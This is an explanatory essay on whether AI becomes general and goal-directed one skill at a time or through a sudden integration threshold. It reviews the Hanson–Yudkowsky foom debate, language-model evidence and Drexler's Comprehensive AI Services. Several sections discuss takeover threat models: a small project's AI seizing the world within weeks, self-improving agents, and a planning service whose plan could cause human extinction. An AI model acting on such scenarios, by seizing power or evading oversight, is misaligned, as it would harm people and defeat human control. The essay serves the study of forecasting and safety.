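# Arguments that AI gains generality and agency one skill at a time

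## The question and the terms it needs

The piecemeal view of AI progress is the claim that an AI system becomes general, and able to pursue goals on its own, by gaining many skills, each of which takes mostly separate work to build. The rival claim is that these skills will at some point combine into one general, goal-directed competence, and that performance will then jump on many tasks at once. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated an early version of this question on their shared blog in 2008, and it remains unsettled.

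Suppose two AI systems pass the same hundred tests, from translating contracts to finding the fault in an engine. Engineers trained the first, the collection, on each task in turn, and its hundred skills have little in common. The second, the generalist, has a single ability that happens to cover every task, something like working out a new problem from what it already knows. On a new test, the collection fails unless the task closely resembles an old one, while the generalist probably passes. Real systems lie somewhere between the two, but it is hard to say exactly where, partly because the number of tasks depends on how they are counted. For example, chess against a copy of oneself and chess against people could be one task or two.

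The difference affects how much warning people get. If real systems resemble the collection, a dangerous ability arrives as one more skill, probably clumsy at first, and people can watch it improve. Hanson told the research group AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that he expects concrete signs of trouble before it is too late. If real systems resemble the generalist, several dangerous abilities could appear together. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the pessimistic case that nobody knows what carried human ancestors over the threshold to general intelligence, so nobody can tell how far a current AI is from a similar threshold by looking at it.

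Safety testing depends on the answer too. If a system is a collection of separate skills, a test shows little beyond the task tested. Testing a generalist gives some information about other tasks, but no tester could list everything it might do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. We would expect roughly this gap if the system were a collection. But the report attributes the gap partly to outdated tests and to test questions that leak into the training data, and leaked questions would inflate a generalist's scores just as much. The gap is therefore weak evidence about whether a system is a collection or a generalist.

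The question also bears on who ends up holding the most capable systems. Hanson, in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* (2018), argues that the main reason to expect one project to pull far ahead of the world would be that AI advances come in unusually large lumps, so that the team that finds a big one passes everyone else. If progress consists of thousands of small gains, no team is likely to find most of them, and capability spreads. Yudkowsky has described the opposite case, in which a seven-day lead becomes a technological gap that a competitor cannot close.

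Developers are now acting on one answer to this question. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) observes that the AI industry has turned from a broad search for general intelligence to the narrower pursuit of coding and AI research. People usually expect that once AI automates its own research, superintelligence (AI far beyond people in most or all ways) will soon follow in every domain. Reed questions this. If skills are mostly separate, a system that is superb at AI research still needs some other way to become good at diplomacy or surgery, though it may find one quickly.

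### Skill, generality and agency

A *skill* is the ability to do one kind of task to a stated standard. Parallel parking within a minute, without touching the kerb, is a skill. "Driving well" doesn't count as one until somebody specifies which roads and how few accidents.

*Generality* is the breadth of tasks a system can do well, including tasks it was not trained for. A caretaker who has only ever mended doors and taps shows a little generality when he copes with an unfamiliar broken boiler. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) recalls that "artificial general intelligence" caught on as a contrast with the narrow systems of the early 2000s, which could each do one thing, such as reading zip codes or filtering spam. When systems were that narrow, it hardly mattered whether "general" meant matching people at most tasks, doing most paid work or learning new things as efficiently as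 a person does. Current systems meet some of these definitions and fall well short of others, and serious people disagree about whether general intelligence has already arrived or is a decade away. Treating generality as a matter of degree avoids having to decide when it arrives.

*Agency* is the ability to pursue a goal through many steps in a changing environment with little help. A traveller shows agency if her flight is cancelled and she still gets to a wedding by taking two trains and borrowing a car. A person or animal can have agency without much generality, or generality without much agency. A homing pigeon gets home through bad weather but can do very little else, while a quiz champion may know something about almost every subject and be unable to organise a house move.

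*Transfer* is improvement on one task caused by training on another. For example, people who speak Spanish learn Italian faster. The collection and the generalist differ most in transfer, since training the collection on its fortieth task doesn't improve its performance on the other sixty.

An *integration threshold* is a point at which separate abilities join into one general, goal-directed competence and performance jumps across many tasks. Learning to read is a rough analogy. A child can spend months learning letter shapes and sounds while still barely able to read, and then, over a few weeks, start to combine these skills and read street signs, menus and comic books. The analogy illustrates the idea but is not evidence that AI will reach such a threshold.

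### Secret sauce, missing gear and lumpiness

People who expect a threshold differ on what would carry a system over it. Some expect a *secret sauce*, a single large discovery that would account for most of general intelligence. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a page in a wiki on disputes in AI safety, frames the question as whether intelligence is more like a car or a city. A car is a single technology that a firm can specialise in making, whereas a city is many separate things that happen to be in one place, and no firm specialises in cities as such.

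A *missing gear* is a last component, possibly small, without which the others do not work together. In Yudkowsky's image, removing a few simple gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass reduces its performance by far more than 2%. His example is feral children, who have human brains but grew up without the habits of thought that culture supplies. That culture may be shallow as an algorithm and still be indispensable. Adding a missing gear could look like a routine fix to the people doing it, whereas finding a secret sauce would be a revolution in the understanding of intelligence. The wiki page *Missing gear for intelligence* documents support for both ideas in Yudkowsky's writings. The seven-day lead suggests a small last part, but elsewhere he writes as if deep secrets about how minds work remain to be found.

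The same page describes a related but looser idea, the payoff threshold. Suppose an AI with an IQ of 30 is useless for AI research, but one with an IQ of 35 can automate part of it. Usefulness jumps because the work requires a minimum level of ability, even if the AI's ability improved only gradually.

*Lumpiness* is the degree to which progress comes in a few large advances rather than many small ones. It describes the history of a field, whereas secret sauce and missing gear describe what a mind needs. Hanson thinks most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small improvements, and he proposed using citations to check whether AI is an exception. Citations are distributed among papers in much the same way in most disciplines, so if machine learning advanced in unusually large lumps, its citations should be unusually unequal. He expected that they would not be. He also conceded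 that the test might miss lumpiness, because citations might reflect only a discovery's rank within its field and not its size.

A field without lumps could still produce a jump, according to *Lumpiness*, from the same wiki. Progress might need many small insights, most of which do nothing visible for the AI until one of them completes the set. A commenter on Hanson's post gave the first atomic bomb as an example. Many small improvements each added nothing to the largest achievable yield, but together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT.

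A secret sauce could also exist without producing a jump. Computers might be too slow or too expensive to exploit it, in which case AI would improve at the pace of the hardware. Researchers may also have found it already. If deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, is the secret sauce, then the leap in understanding is in the past, and further progress will come from scaling it up and tinkering with it.

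### How developers make a model, and then an agent

Current systems start with *pretraining*. Developers train a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, to predict the next piece of text across an immense body of writing, adjusting the strengths of its connections whenever it predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The data has widened over time. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists public and private datasets and synthetic data alongside information from the public internet.

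The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward the model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, no human needs to judge it. Models trained this way learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the progress since January 2025 to later-stage training and to the extra computing power that models use while working on a problem.

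A model on its own only produces outputs. Developers turn it into an *agent* by adding a *scaffold*, ordinary software that gives the model tools such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer. The scaffold also feeds the results back to the model so that it can choose the next step. Some of an agent's agency may therefore come from the scaffold.

Both sides can find support in this recipe. Pretraining uses one objective and one body of data and yields a model that can do thousands of things nobody listed beforehand, which looks like the generalist. Reinforcement learning on maths, then code, then operating a web browser looks much more like the collection. Knowing how developers trained a model is not enough to tell what the training built inside it, because a hundred separate training tasks could in principle all strengthen one shared ability.

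### Structure, speed and suddenness

Arguments about the piecemeal view often go wrong because they confuse three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others. The first claim is about *structure*, or whether competence consists of many separate skills or a few shared abilities. The second is about *speed*, or how much AI improves in a year. The third is about *suddenness*, or whether improvement departs from its earlier trend.

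People most often confuse speed with suddenness. The 2020 essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses firearms to show that progress can be fast without being sudden. The arquebus was more damaging than the crossbow and easier to use, but slower and much less accurate. The musket improved on it, and later the rifle did too. Firearms improved dramatically faster during the industrial revolution, but still without a jump. The blog Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but dangerous to ski down. The blog was discussing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts that AI will go, without jumps, from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

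Suddenness can be measured in years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some metric well above its extrapolated trend, and its size as the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that would have produced the same gain. Computer chess had a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seem rare in the history of technology, and AI Impacts had verified about five such jumps.

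The answer depends on the metric, however, and this was much of what Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about. Yudkowsky was responding to an essay by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects gradual change. Christiano held that there will be very powerful AI before there is incredibly powerful AI. Yudkowsky replied that this may well be true and still not help. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, he argued, but those were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Designs can improve gradually even when results improve abruptly.

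Structure is largely independent of both. Hanson thinks intelligence consists of many small parts, yet he expects rapid change once AI can replace most human workers, though across the world rather than inside one project. Someone else could believe that intelligence is a single shared ability that grows a little every year. The integration threshold is a claim about both structure and suddenness, so an opponent can deny that the abilities join, or accept that they join but deny that a sudden jump follows.

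The piecemeal view comes in several versions. Hanson treats a mind as a large collection of modules, most of them useful for only some tasks. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, expects general capability to take the form of a growing range of AI services, each delivering a bounded result with bounded resources and time. Others expect networks of specialised agents that hand work to one another to become general before any single agent does. Researchers who study jaggedness, the unevenness of an AI system's skills relative to the human pattern, look for separate skills within a single model. Some also treat agency as a bundle of abilities, such as planning and remembering, that can improve at different rates.

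Others expect AI to gain many abilities together. Yudkowsky suspects that general intelligence has a critical threshold, beyond which small additions to a design let a system do whole new families of tasks at once. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) predicts that a different and far more efficient kind of AI will emerge suddenly, in one place, while the world is unprepared.

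## The view that intelligence is many small tools

Hanson doubts that a sudden takeoff will happen because of his view of what intelligence consists of. He was responding to a scenario that he and Yudkowsky call *foom*, in which one small project builds an AI that starts out weaker than a single person with ordinary tools and becomes strong enough to take over the world within weeks. Hanson expects machines to beat people at nearly every mental task eventually, but he doubts that one machine could reach that level far ahead of everyone else.

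### The argument, premise by premise

Hanson made the case most fully in *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Three years earlier, he had mocked the alternative by imagining someone who discovers a theory of "betterness". That person becomes healthier, richer and sexier, then gets better at the theory itself, and soon rules the world. Nobody worries about this happening, because better hair and better jokes have no common cause to discover, and Hanson thinks "intelligence" is nearly as loose a word as "betterness".

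One commenter found the comparison unfair, since it is at least coherent to look for a mechanism behind all kinds of thinking. That seems right, and a definition can't rule out such a mechanism. A girl's average mark across ten school subjects may rise because she worked harder at each of them, or because she got glasses. Hanson accepts that removing an artificial handicap, such as a drug that dulls the mind, can improve many abilities at once, as the glasses did. But an AI that lacked a general mechanism would be in much the same state as the drugged person, even though nobody had handicapped it.

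The next premise is that each mental task uses many *modules*, parts of a brain or program that each do a limited job. Ordering lunch in a foreign city might take vision, a memory for words, some arithmetic and a sense of what waiters expect. Hanson cites brain research for this in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). The researcher Luke Muehlhauser quotes the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016) and ranks Hanson among the best-informed critics of foom. But he agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites support him much less strongly than Hanson's flat assertions suggest.

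Even if the premise is true, it matters how the modules combine. Suppose a job draws on fifty of them. If their contributions simply add up, doubling the quality of one improves the result by 2%, and Hanson's picture holds. But suppose the job fails whenever any module fails, and forty-nine always work while the fiftieth works one time in ten. Fixing the fiftieth raises the success rate from 10% to 100%, and does the same for any other job that module was holding back. Hanson's argument depends on contributions roughly adding up, which he mostly takes for granted.

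He then estimates that a system with broad abilities probably needs thousands of good modules, and that a system good at innovating across the same range needs as many. The figure is a guess, but he thinks it is large partly because software is fragile, so programmers spend much of their effort writing near-copies of old modules that work in slightly different settings. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he also argued that most of the value of tools, whether in firms, schools or whole industries, lies in the many specific ones and little of it in the few general ones. He suspects that people who expect intelligence to be different are picturing someone like the mathematician John von Neumann and assuming that he was better at five deep things rather than at 100,000 small ones.

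But the survey of tools leaves out the people who use them. The dispute is about the brain, and a carpenter with forty tools learned to use all of them with the same brain.

Hanson's last premise is that getting many details right matters more than *architecture*, the overall plan for how a system's parts fit together. He worked in AI research for nine years, until about twenty years before he wrote the essay, and says he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. Researchers mostly rediscovered variations on old designs, and good ideas often weren't practical until hardware got cheaper.

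A reader of another Hanson post, about programs that play the board game Go, gave figures for a different game, Arimaa. The winning Arimaa program had gained about 400 points in its last year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Two changes had added about 80 points each, a few had added 25 to 35, and many more had added small amounts. This is roughly the pattern Hanson expects, although the top two changes supplied about 40% of the gain. The figures also come only from engineers tuning an existing design, which is where details would matter most, so they are weak evidence about what a new design can do.

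Hanson concludes from these premises that there is no single part of intelligence that someone could improve to make the whole much better. To out-innovate the world, a project would need much better versions of thousands of modules, which he thinks is beyond even a project the size of the Manhattan Project. He compares believers in foom to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that a powerful thing called "industry" is coming and that it will involve iron and coal. That person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and using it to rule his town. Real industry took thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places.

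A commenter replied with the example of the shipping container. Malcom McLean invented no new ship, lorry or port, yet his container changed how global trade was organised. It shows that a simple idea can make many existing parts work better together, but it did not let one project take over, since ports, railways and rival shipping lines adopted it too. So even if a big architectural insight exists, Hanson could still be right that its discoverer would not rule the world.

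### Irreducible detail

Hanson's *Irreducible Detail* (2014) argues against expecting a grand theory of intelligence. In several fields, he points out, the best general theories imply that they leave much of the detail unexplained. Finance theory implies that few people can often predict a particular share's returns, because that ability would be too valuable to be cheap. Codebreakers have no general way to break all codes, so they must learn specific weaknesses. Ecologists can explain why species fit their surroundings, but no simple theory could have predicted which beetle lives in which forest. Hanson thinks intelligence is similar, and that brains and software are smart mainly because they contain many powerful tools, none of them fully general.

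A commenter noted a difference between these examples. Some systems have a fixed limit on how well anyone can predict them, while others adapt to each new theory and so stay unpredictable. Share prices, for instance, move when traders learn a new trick, but Finnish grammar doesn't change because a machine has learned it.

The argument has a larger gap. Even if the world is full of detail that no theory can compress, and a competent mind needs to hold a great deal of it, engineers may not have to put it in piece by piece. A fairly simple learning method could absorb it from examples, as a child picks up thousands of irregular facts about a language without being taught each one. Most of the later evidence concerns this gap.

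### Content and architecture in the 2008 debate

Hanson opened his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, republished in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), by describing an imaginary company called UberTool. The company owns tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

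Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would speed up the building of better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group with the right insight could get far ahead of everyone else, this one should have, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

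Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case differed from AI in how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to improve. The computer mouse saved Engelbart some time but didn't change his brain, whereas an AI that designs better AI could apply the design to itself. Engelbart's failed attempt had only a weak feedback loop, so it is better evidence about tools that people use than about AI that rewrites itself.

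This reflected a disagreement about where ability comes from. Yudkowsky stressed architecture. When he debated Hanson in person in 2011, he guessed that about ten insights, perhaps only one or two important ones, separated existing AI from the human level. Hanson stressed content, meaning everything a mind or a society has learned, from how to swing an axe to how to run a laboratory. He said that if some people were given better brains and left in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has so much accumulated content.

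If Hanson is right about content, a clever newcomer has to catch up with the world before overtaking it. Hanson also said that the best competitor's lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks when information leaks or competitors share standards. Early life wiped out every trace of its rivals, while farming and industry left much more room for them. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, and took it as a good sign for the future.

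### Cyc, AlphaGo Zero and the score so far

Hanson's belief in the importance of content led him to support Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat and his colleagues entered facts about the world by hand, in a logical language that a program could reason with. Lenat believed that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, and that people should therefore code knowledge until a system knew enough to read and learn for itself. In 2008 Hanson found this reasonable and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge.

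Yudkowsky thought that Cyc understood almost nothing. He proposed testing a system by replacing every English word in it with a random label and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would play exactly as well as before, but Cyc might be able to do little more than count.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Modern systems learned from ordinary text and didn't need its millions of hand-written statements. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Lenat might have collected too little content, or the wrong kind. But Lenat's view that AI needs a great deal of knowledge has held up better than his plan to have people type it in. Language models, which learn to predict text, became useful by taking in an enormous amount of human knowledge.

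AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in October 2017, seemed to show that even human content was unnecessary. It learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and passed the human level within three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted it as evidence for his side, partly because it used a single neural network where earlier versions had needed two. The program also got stronger by ignoring the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky argued that, on Hanson's view, one laboratory should have needed components from many suppliers and so should not have pulled so far ahead. He granted that Google's special chips or DeepMind's expertise might explain why nobody else could build the same thing.

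Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for narrow tools to improve quickly. He was asking how fast one system could gain on the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Two years later he told AI Impacts that AlphaGo, the program's predecessor, was a lump, but no bigger than the lumps of the previous seventy years of computing.

The reply is partly right. A Go program can generate unlimited practice games, and the rules determine who won. Most of life isn't like that, and DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II, where players can't see the whole map, started from human games. Still, AlphaGo Zero should have made anyone less confident that human know-how is hard to replace, because Go had been a standard example of know-how that took people centuries to build.

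In 2023 a reader reviewed the whole debate, scored both men's predictions and put Hanson slightly ahead. Hanson's predictions about computing power counted heavily in his favour. Yudkowsky had expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware, and had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. Hanson had said that AI advances when hardware gets cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, which describes the decade after 2012 fairly well.

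Hanson also did well on whether AI projects could use one another's improvements. Yudkowsky had expected their designs to be too different for that, while Hanson had expected designs to converge, as they do in most young industries. Most developers did settle on one kind of neural network, the *transformer*. Other readers disputed part of this score, pointing out that developers still train most new models from scratch and that nobody can easily move what one language model has learned into another. Yudkowsky earned a point on Cyc and a smaller one for expecting AI to arrive before working copies of human brains.

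The tally doesn't settle the module argument, because neither man made a clear enough prediction about its central issue. Yudkowsky has since said that on Hanson's view nothing like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, should have existed, and that simple designs turned out to generalise even better than he himself had argued. He had expected breadth, writing that an AI with humanlike skill at biology research would need a mind that could learn many other jobs, much as an economy that makes toasters can also make light bulbs. But he never plainly predicted in the debate that a simple design would be enough.

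### One training method and thousands of skills

Hanson's argument is most vulnerable to the evidence from large language models. Rereading Yudkowsky's post on AlphaGo Zero some years later, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo remarked that much of it applied equally to GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, standard transformer with a great deal of computing power had beaten all sorts of specialised programs, often after seeing only a few examples of the task. Pretraining produced the ability to translate French as well as the ability to explain a joke, so nobody had to write a separate module for each.

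Hanson could set AlphaGo Zero aside because Go was one narrow task, but he can't do the same with language models. They have the breadth he thought would take thousands of separate improvements. If a larger training run improves a model's law, chemistry and French together, then developers can improve intelligence broadly without working on each skill separately.

The training method is short, but a defender of Hanson can answer that the thousands of parts still exist in the training data and in the network's huge set of *weights*, the strengths of its connections. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay that disputes Yudkowsky's forecast of disaster, describes training on human thoughts as distilling human minds, so that "humans in produces humans out". On this account, a language model is good at so much because millions of people had already done the detailed work and written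 it down.

How developers spend their time offers some support for this view. Google's paper on PaLM 2, a language model from 2023, listed 18 people for work on data, more than it listed for architecture. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3 rather than a few big ones. Others reply that the main difference between those two models was more computing power, and that someone will eventually match GPT-4 with very simple code.

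The answer keeps the claim that competence contains a mass of detail, but it gives up Hanson's reason for thinking that the detail is slow to acquire. In 2014 he argued that being much better at learning would mean being much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which is very hard for a small project. Pretraining turned out to be one kind of learning that covers a great many subjects. But it is extremely expensive and depends on text that much of humanity wrote, so it gives little help to a small project working alone.

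In 2022, Hanson agreed that the new models were producing impressive results on an impressively wide range of tasks with relatively simple designs. He also agreed that architecture seemed to have a substantial influence, though not obviously more than in earlier AI. But he noted that the best systems were not far ahead of the second and third best. This is probably his strongest remaining point against a runaway project, and it doesn't depend on intelligence being modular, since rivals can stay close by reading the same research and buying similar chips.

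### The emulation exception

Hanson does accept that brain emulation could plausibly produce a sudden gain. A *brain emulation*, or "em", is a computer model of a particular person's brain, copied from a detailed scan and run as software. Hanson observes that an em that almost works is not much use, so the value of the technology could jump when the first one works properly. Nobody would need to build the modules or even understand them, because the project would copy a great deal of intelligence from a human to a machine all at once instead of creating it.

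Hanson expects a threshold where half-finished versions are worthless, and gradual progress where they are useful. Ordinary software progresses gradually, because someone will usually buy a program that does half a job.

Language models, like ems, copy human abilities in bulk without their makers understanding the parts, though they copy from what people wrote rather than from brain tissue. The big difference is that half-working language models turned out to be useful, or at least interesting, so people could watch them improve from one version to the next. By Hanson's own test, this route should produce fast progress without a jump. By the same test, that may not hold for AI that works alone on long projects, since an assistant that ruins one project in three may be worth very little.

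### A forecast that failed

In the 2014 essay, Hanson wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". He told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several, and that the boom at the time looked much like earlier ones. He asked researchers how far their specialities had come in the past twenty years and projected that rate forward. He trusted this more than asking them when human-level AI would arrive, because people who have worked on a problem for two decades know its difficulties.

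The forecast has fared badly. Toner notes that only seven years after the interview, some serious people think general intelligence has already arrived. Some of Hanson's allies doubted the forecast early. In 2016 the engineer J. Storrs Hall commented under Muehlhauser's post that Hanson was probably right about foom, but that it was very shaky to assume AI was unlikely within a century while ems were likely. Hall expected that once AI started to work, it would attract money and talent that would speed it up.

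Hanson said in 2019 that past rates of progress, which his method relies on, are a good guide only while researchers keep using similar tools on similar problems. The tools then changed, and general models overtook the work of specialists who had spent years on separate programs for translation or answering questions.

How much the failed forecast damages the module argument depends on why it failed. Predicting a date requires both a count of the missing parts and the rate at which they are added, so Hanson could have been wrong about either. Intelligence may never have needed thousands of parts, or it may have needed them and training began to supply them by the thousand. The failure alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but the huge amount of data that language models need fits the second better, because a system that had found one simple secret of thought should not need so much.

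Hanson's later arguments depend less on the number of modules. The summary of a podcast by Hanson and Hanania (2023), *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, gives his view that firms are already superintelligences of a kind and improve only slowly. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a firm is made up of people whose brains change little from year to year, while an AI's parts could change much more.

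Also in March 2023, Hanson considered whether text predictors might match or exceed human performance, given enough data and hardware. He wrote that even this would not be enough for foom, because such a system would also need to be very good at designing and testing new AI architectures. He was surely right that broad competence differs from the ability to improve AI. But developers have since chosen to pursue skill in coding and AI research, so this is now the obstacle they are working hardest to remove.

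## The view that general intelligence is a collection of services

Hanson's many small tools sit inside one mind or program. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, puts them in separate programs and argues that together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, without being an agent. He calls this model Comprehensive AI Services. At the time, most writing on superintelligence imagined a single artificial mind with its own goals. Drexler thought people had taken this picture from biology, where minds evolved to guide organisms through life, and that engineers had no reason to copy it.

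### What counts as a service

Drexler defines services as "tasks performed to serve a client". The client may be a person who wants a letter translated, or another program, such as a self-driving car's route planner, which needs information about what is in the cameras' view. An AI pursuing its own purposes would not be providing a service, however clever it was.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) worded the stricter definition, with its bounds on results, resources and time, in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. The bounds apply to the job, but the knowledge used to do it can be of any breadth. Drexler's main example is a translator, which would handle difficult texts better if it knew psychology, geophysics and engineering. It might know more than any person alive, but each job would still begin with a text in one language and end with a text in another. Drexler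 also thinks that optimising a system for quality and low cost makes it narrower, because computation used for anything else is wasted. He writes that the optimised parts of an AI development system will therefore have no spare time to think about world domination.

This is less reassuring when the service produces plans. Wei Dai, commenting under Shah's summary, imagined asking a planning service for a way to cure cancer. The service could finish on time and within budget and still produce a plan that causes human extinction. Shah agreed that the danger would then lie in the plan. He suspected that the danger would be easier to deal with there, but couldn't say why.

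### Learning and competence

Drexler thinks the usual definitions of superintelligence mix up the ability to learn with the ability to perform tasks. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and a surgeon intelligent because of what she can already do. The two abilities usually go together in humans, but an expert could still solve hard problems if a drug stopped her from forming long-term memories.

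AI developers routinely separate learning from use. They train a system, freeze it and release it, and the released version can work for years without learning anything. Meanwhile, a company can collect millions of miles of driving experience a day from a fleet of self-driving cars, train a better version centrally and send it to every car.

The distinction matters for safety because engineers can test a frozen system at length before anyone uses it, while a system that keeps changing is hard to test. Shah objected that people mostly worry about systems that do learn or plan while they work, for instance by using an external memory. His objection is stronger now because developers often give agents a memory. The network's weights stay fixed, but the agent's behavior can depend on notes it wrote days earlier.

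### A service that builds services

A collection of services can't do a task that nobody has built a service for. Drexler answers that building a service is also a task, so another service can do it. He equates general intelligence with the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. Suppose a hospital wants a program to read a new kind of scan. Development services would work out what the hospital needs, gather data, train a system, test it and deliver it. These services don't need to learn to read scans themselves, and the job leaves them unchanged. With people, learning to do something looks very different from building a machine to do it, but Drexler thinks this difference largely disappears in software.

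The model includes agents as one more product, such as a stable agent that a customer orders to run a warehouse. But Drexler denied that progress in AI depends on an agent improving itself, since ordinary research with many separate tools already improves AI and can be automated step by step. He also thought self-improving agents would have little practical appeal, because no single job requires every ability and anyone who could build such an agent could use the same technology to supply the services directly.

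Drexler didn't think this made such agents impossible. In the same report he wrote that so many people want to build them that they will probably appear unless someone actively prevents it, and that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. He predicted that comprehensive services would arrive first. Dai asked why agents would come later at all, since someone could assemble one from services as soon as the services were good enough. The best explanation Dai could find in the report was a remark that general agents are widely thought to need conceptual breakthroughs. Shah, who shared Drexler's intuition, agreed that the arguments for it were not strong enough to convince everybody.

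### How a request finds its service

Drexler's evidence that broad ability comes from coordinating narrower abilities is mostly about organisations. A chemical company can do what no individual can, because its chemists, accountants, engineers and sales staff know different things, and the people who coordinate them need only some of that knowledge. He argues that a single opaque system with all of these abilities would reproduce the same divisions internally, where nobody could see them.

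He also points to a translation system that Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017. It contained thousands of small networks and a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to several of them. Nobody assigned the networks specialities, but during training they came to handle different aspects of grammar and meaning. So division of labour can help even within a task that looks indivisible. But the networks learned their specialities by training together inside one system, which is quite different from a market of separate services.

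Drexler explains how a large collection of services could work as a whole by imagining a space of all possible tasks, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers part of the space, like a tile. Broader services cover more of it, and gaps are tasks that no existing service can do. He thinks engineers could build this space more or less literally. Neural networks already turn images, sentences and products into *embeddings*, lists of numbers arranged so that similar things have similar lists. Developers could train embeddings for tasks and services together.

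Say a company wants a Hungarian chemistry patent in Portuguese. The process might go like this, with invented numbers:

1. A network turns the request into an embedding. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of entries, but suppose there are three, showing how far the task involves translation, chemistry and images. The request is (0.8, 0.6, 0).
2. The system compares the request with the embedding of each service. A common measure is cosine similarity, (q · k) / (|q| |k|), where q is the request and k is the service. For lists of length 1, as here, this means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A general translator at (1, 0, 0) scores 0.8, a chemistry tutor at (0, 1, 0) scores 0.6 and a program that identifies leaves at (0, 0, 1) scores 0. A translator of chemistry papers at (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 0.96 and gets the job.
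3. If the best service is close but not good enough, perhaps because it has seen little Hungarian, developers or other services can train it a bit further.
4. If nothing is close, the request goes to a service that specialises in training new services. It covers a much larger area, but the first customer has to wait, and somebody has to pay for data and computing power. Once the new service exists, later customers can use it immediately.
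5. If that fails too, the request goes to AI research services, which search through network designs, training methods and data sets for something that can fill the gap.

The search itself is easy. Drexler cites a 2017 algorithm that could find a hundred close neighbours among more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds. The online retailer Alibaba used the algorithm to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

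Putting the services in the right places is harder. An online shop can learn which products are alike from millions of purchases, but a new task has no record of which services did it well. Many requests also don't belong at any single point. "Get our medicine approved in Brazil" needs translation, law and statistics, and somebody has to notice if the trial data won't satisfy the regulator. A nearest-neighbour search can find a service for each part once something has worked out what the parts are. Drexler gives that work to coordinating services, but several critics doubted that these could stay narrow.

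### One system or many

Shah doubted that a structured collection of services would stay competitive. He observed that *end-to-end training*, in which one system learns to go from raw input to final result without engineers designing separate stages, had won in computer vision and language and seemed to be winning in robotics. He accepted that services would come first, since structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single general agent to do better at most tasks once somebody could build one.

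Shah's examples supported his argument less than they seemed to, because a vision system trained end to end still only does vision, and so works well as a service. Drexler had replied similarly that end-to-end training is powerful within a task and that breadth comes from combining tasks. Shah needed an example of a single system, trained across many tasks, that outperformed specialised ones. Language models provided one within a few years. Drexler had written that it was difficult to imagine what generalisation by a single system could even mean across the full range of human knowledge, and this is among the claims in his report that have aged worst.

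In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He agreed with Drexler that services would probably replace people at most difficult mental jobs well before any single system could do everything, and his doubts were mainly about what would happen afterwards.

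People use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a legal service, a medical service and a tutoring service all need the ability to follow a long argument and infer what the client meant, building that ability three times is wasteful. Ngo expected developers to merge such services, and to prefer a merged system that could learn new jobs quickly, as people do. He thought such a system would be the kind of general AI that Drexler hoped to do without.

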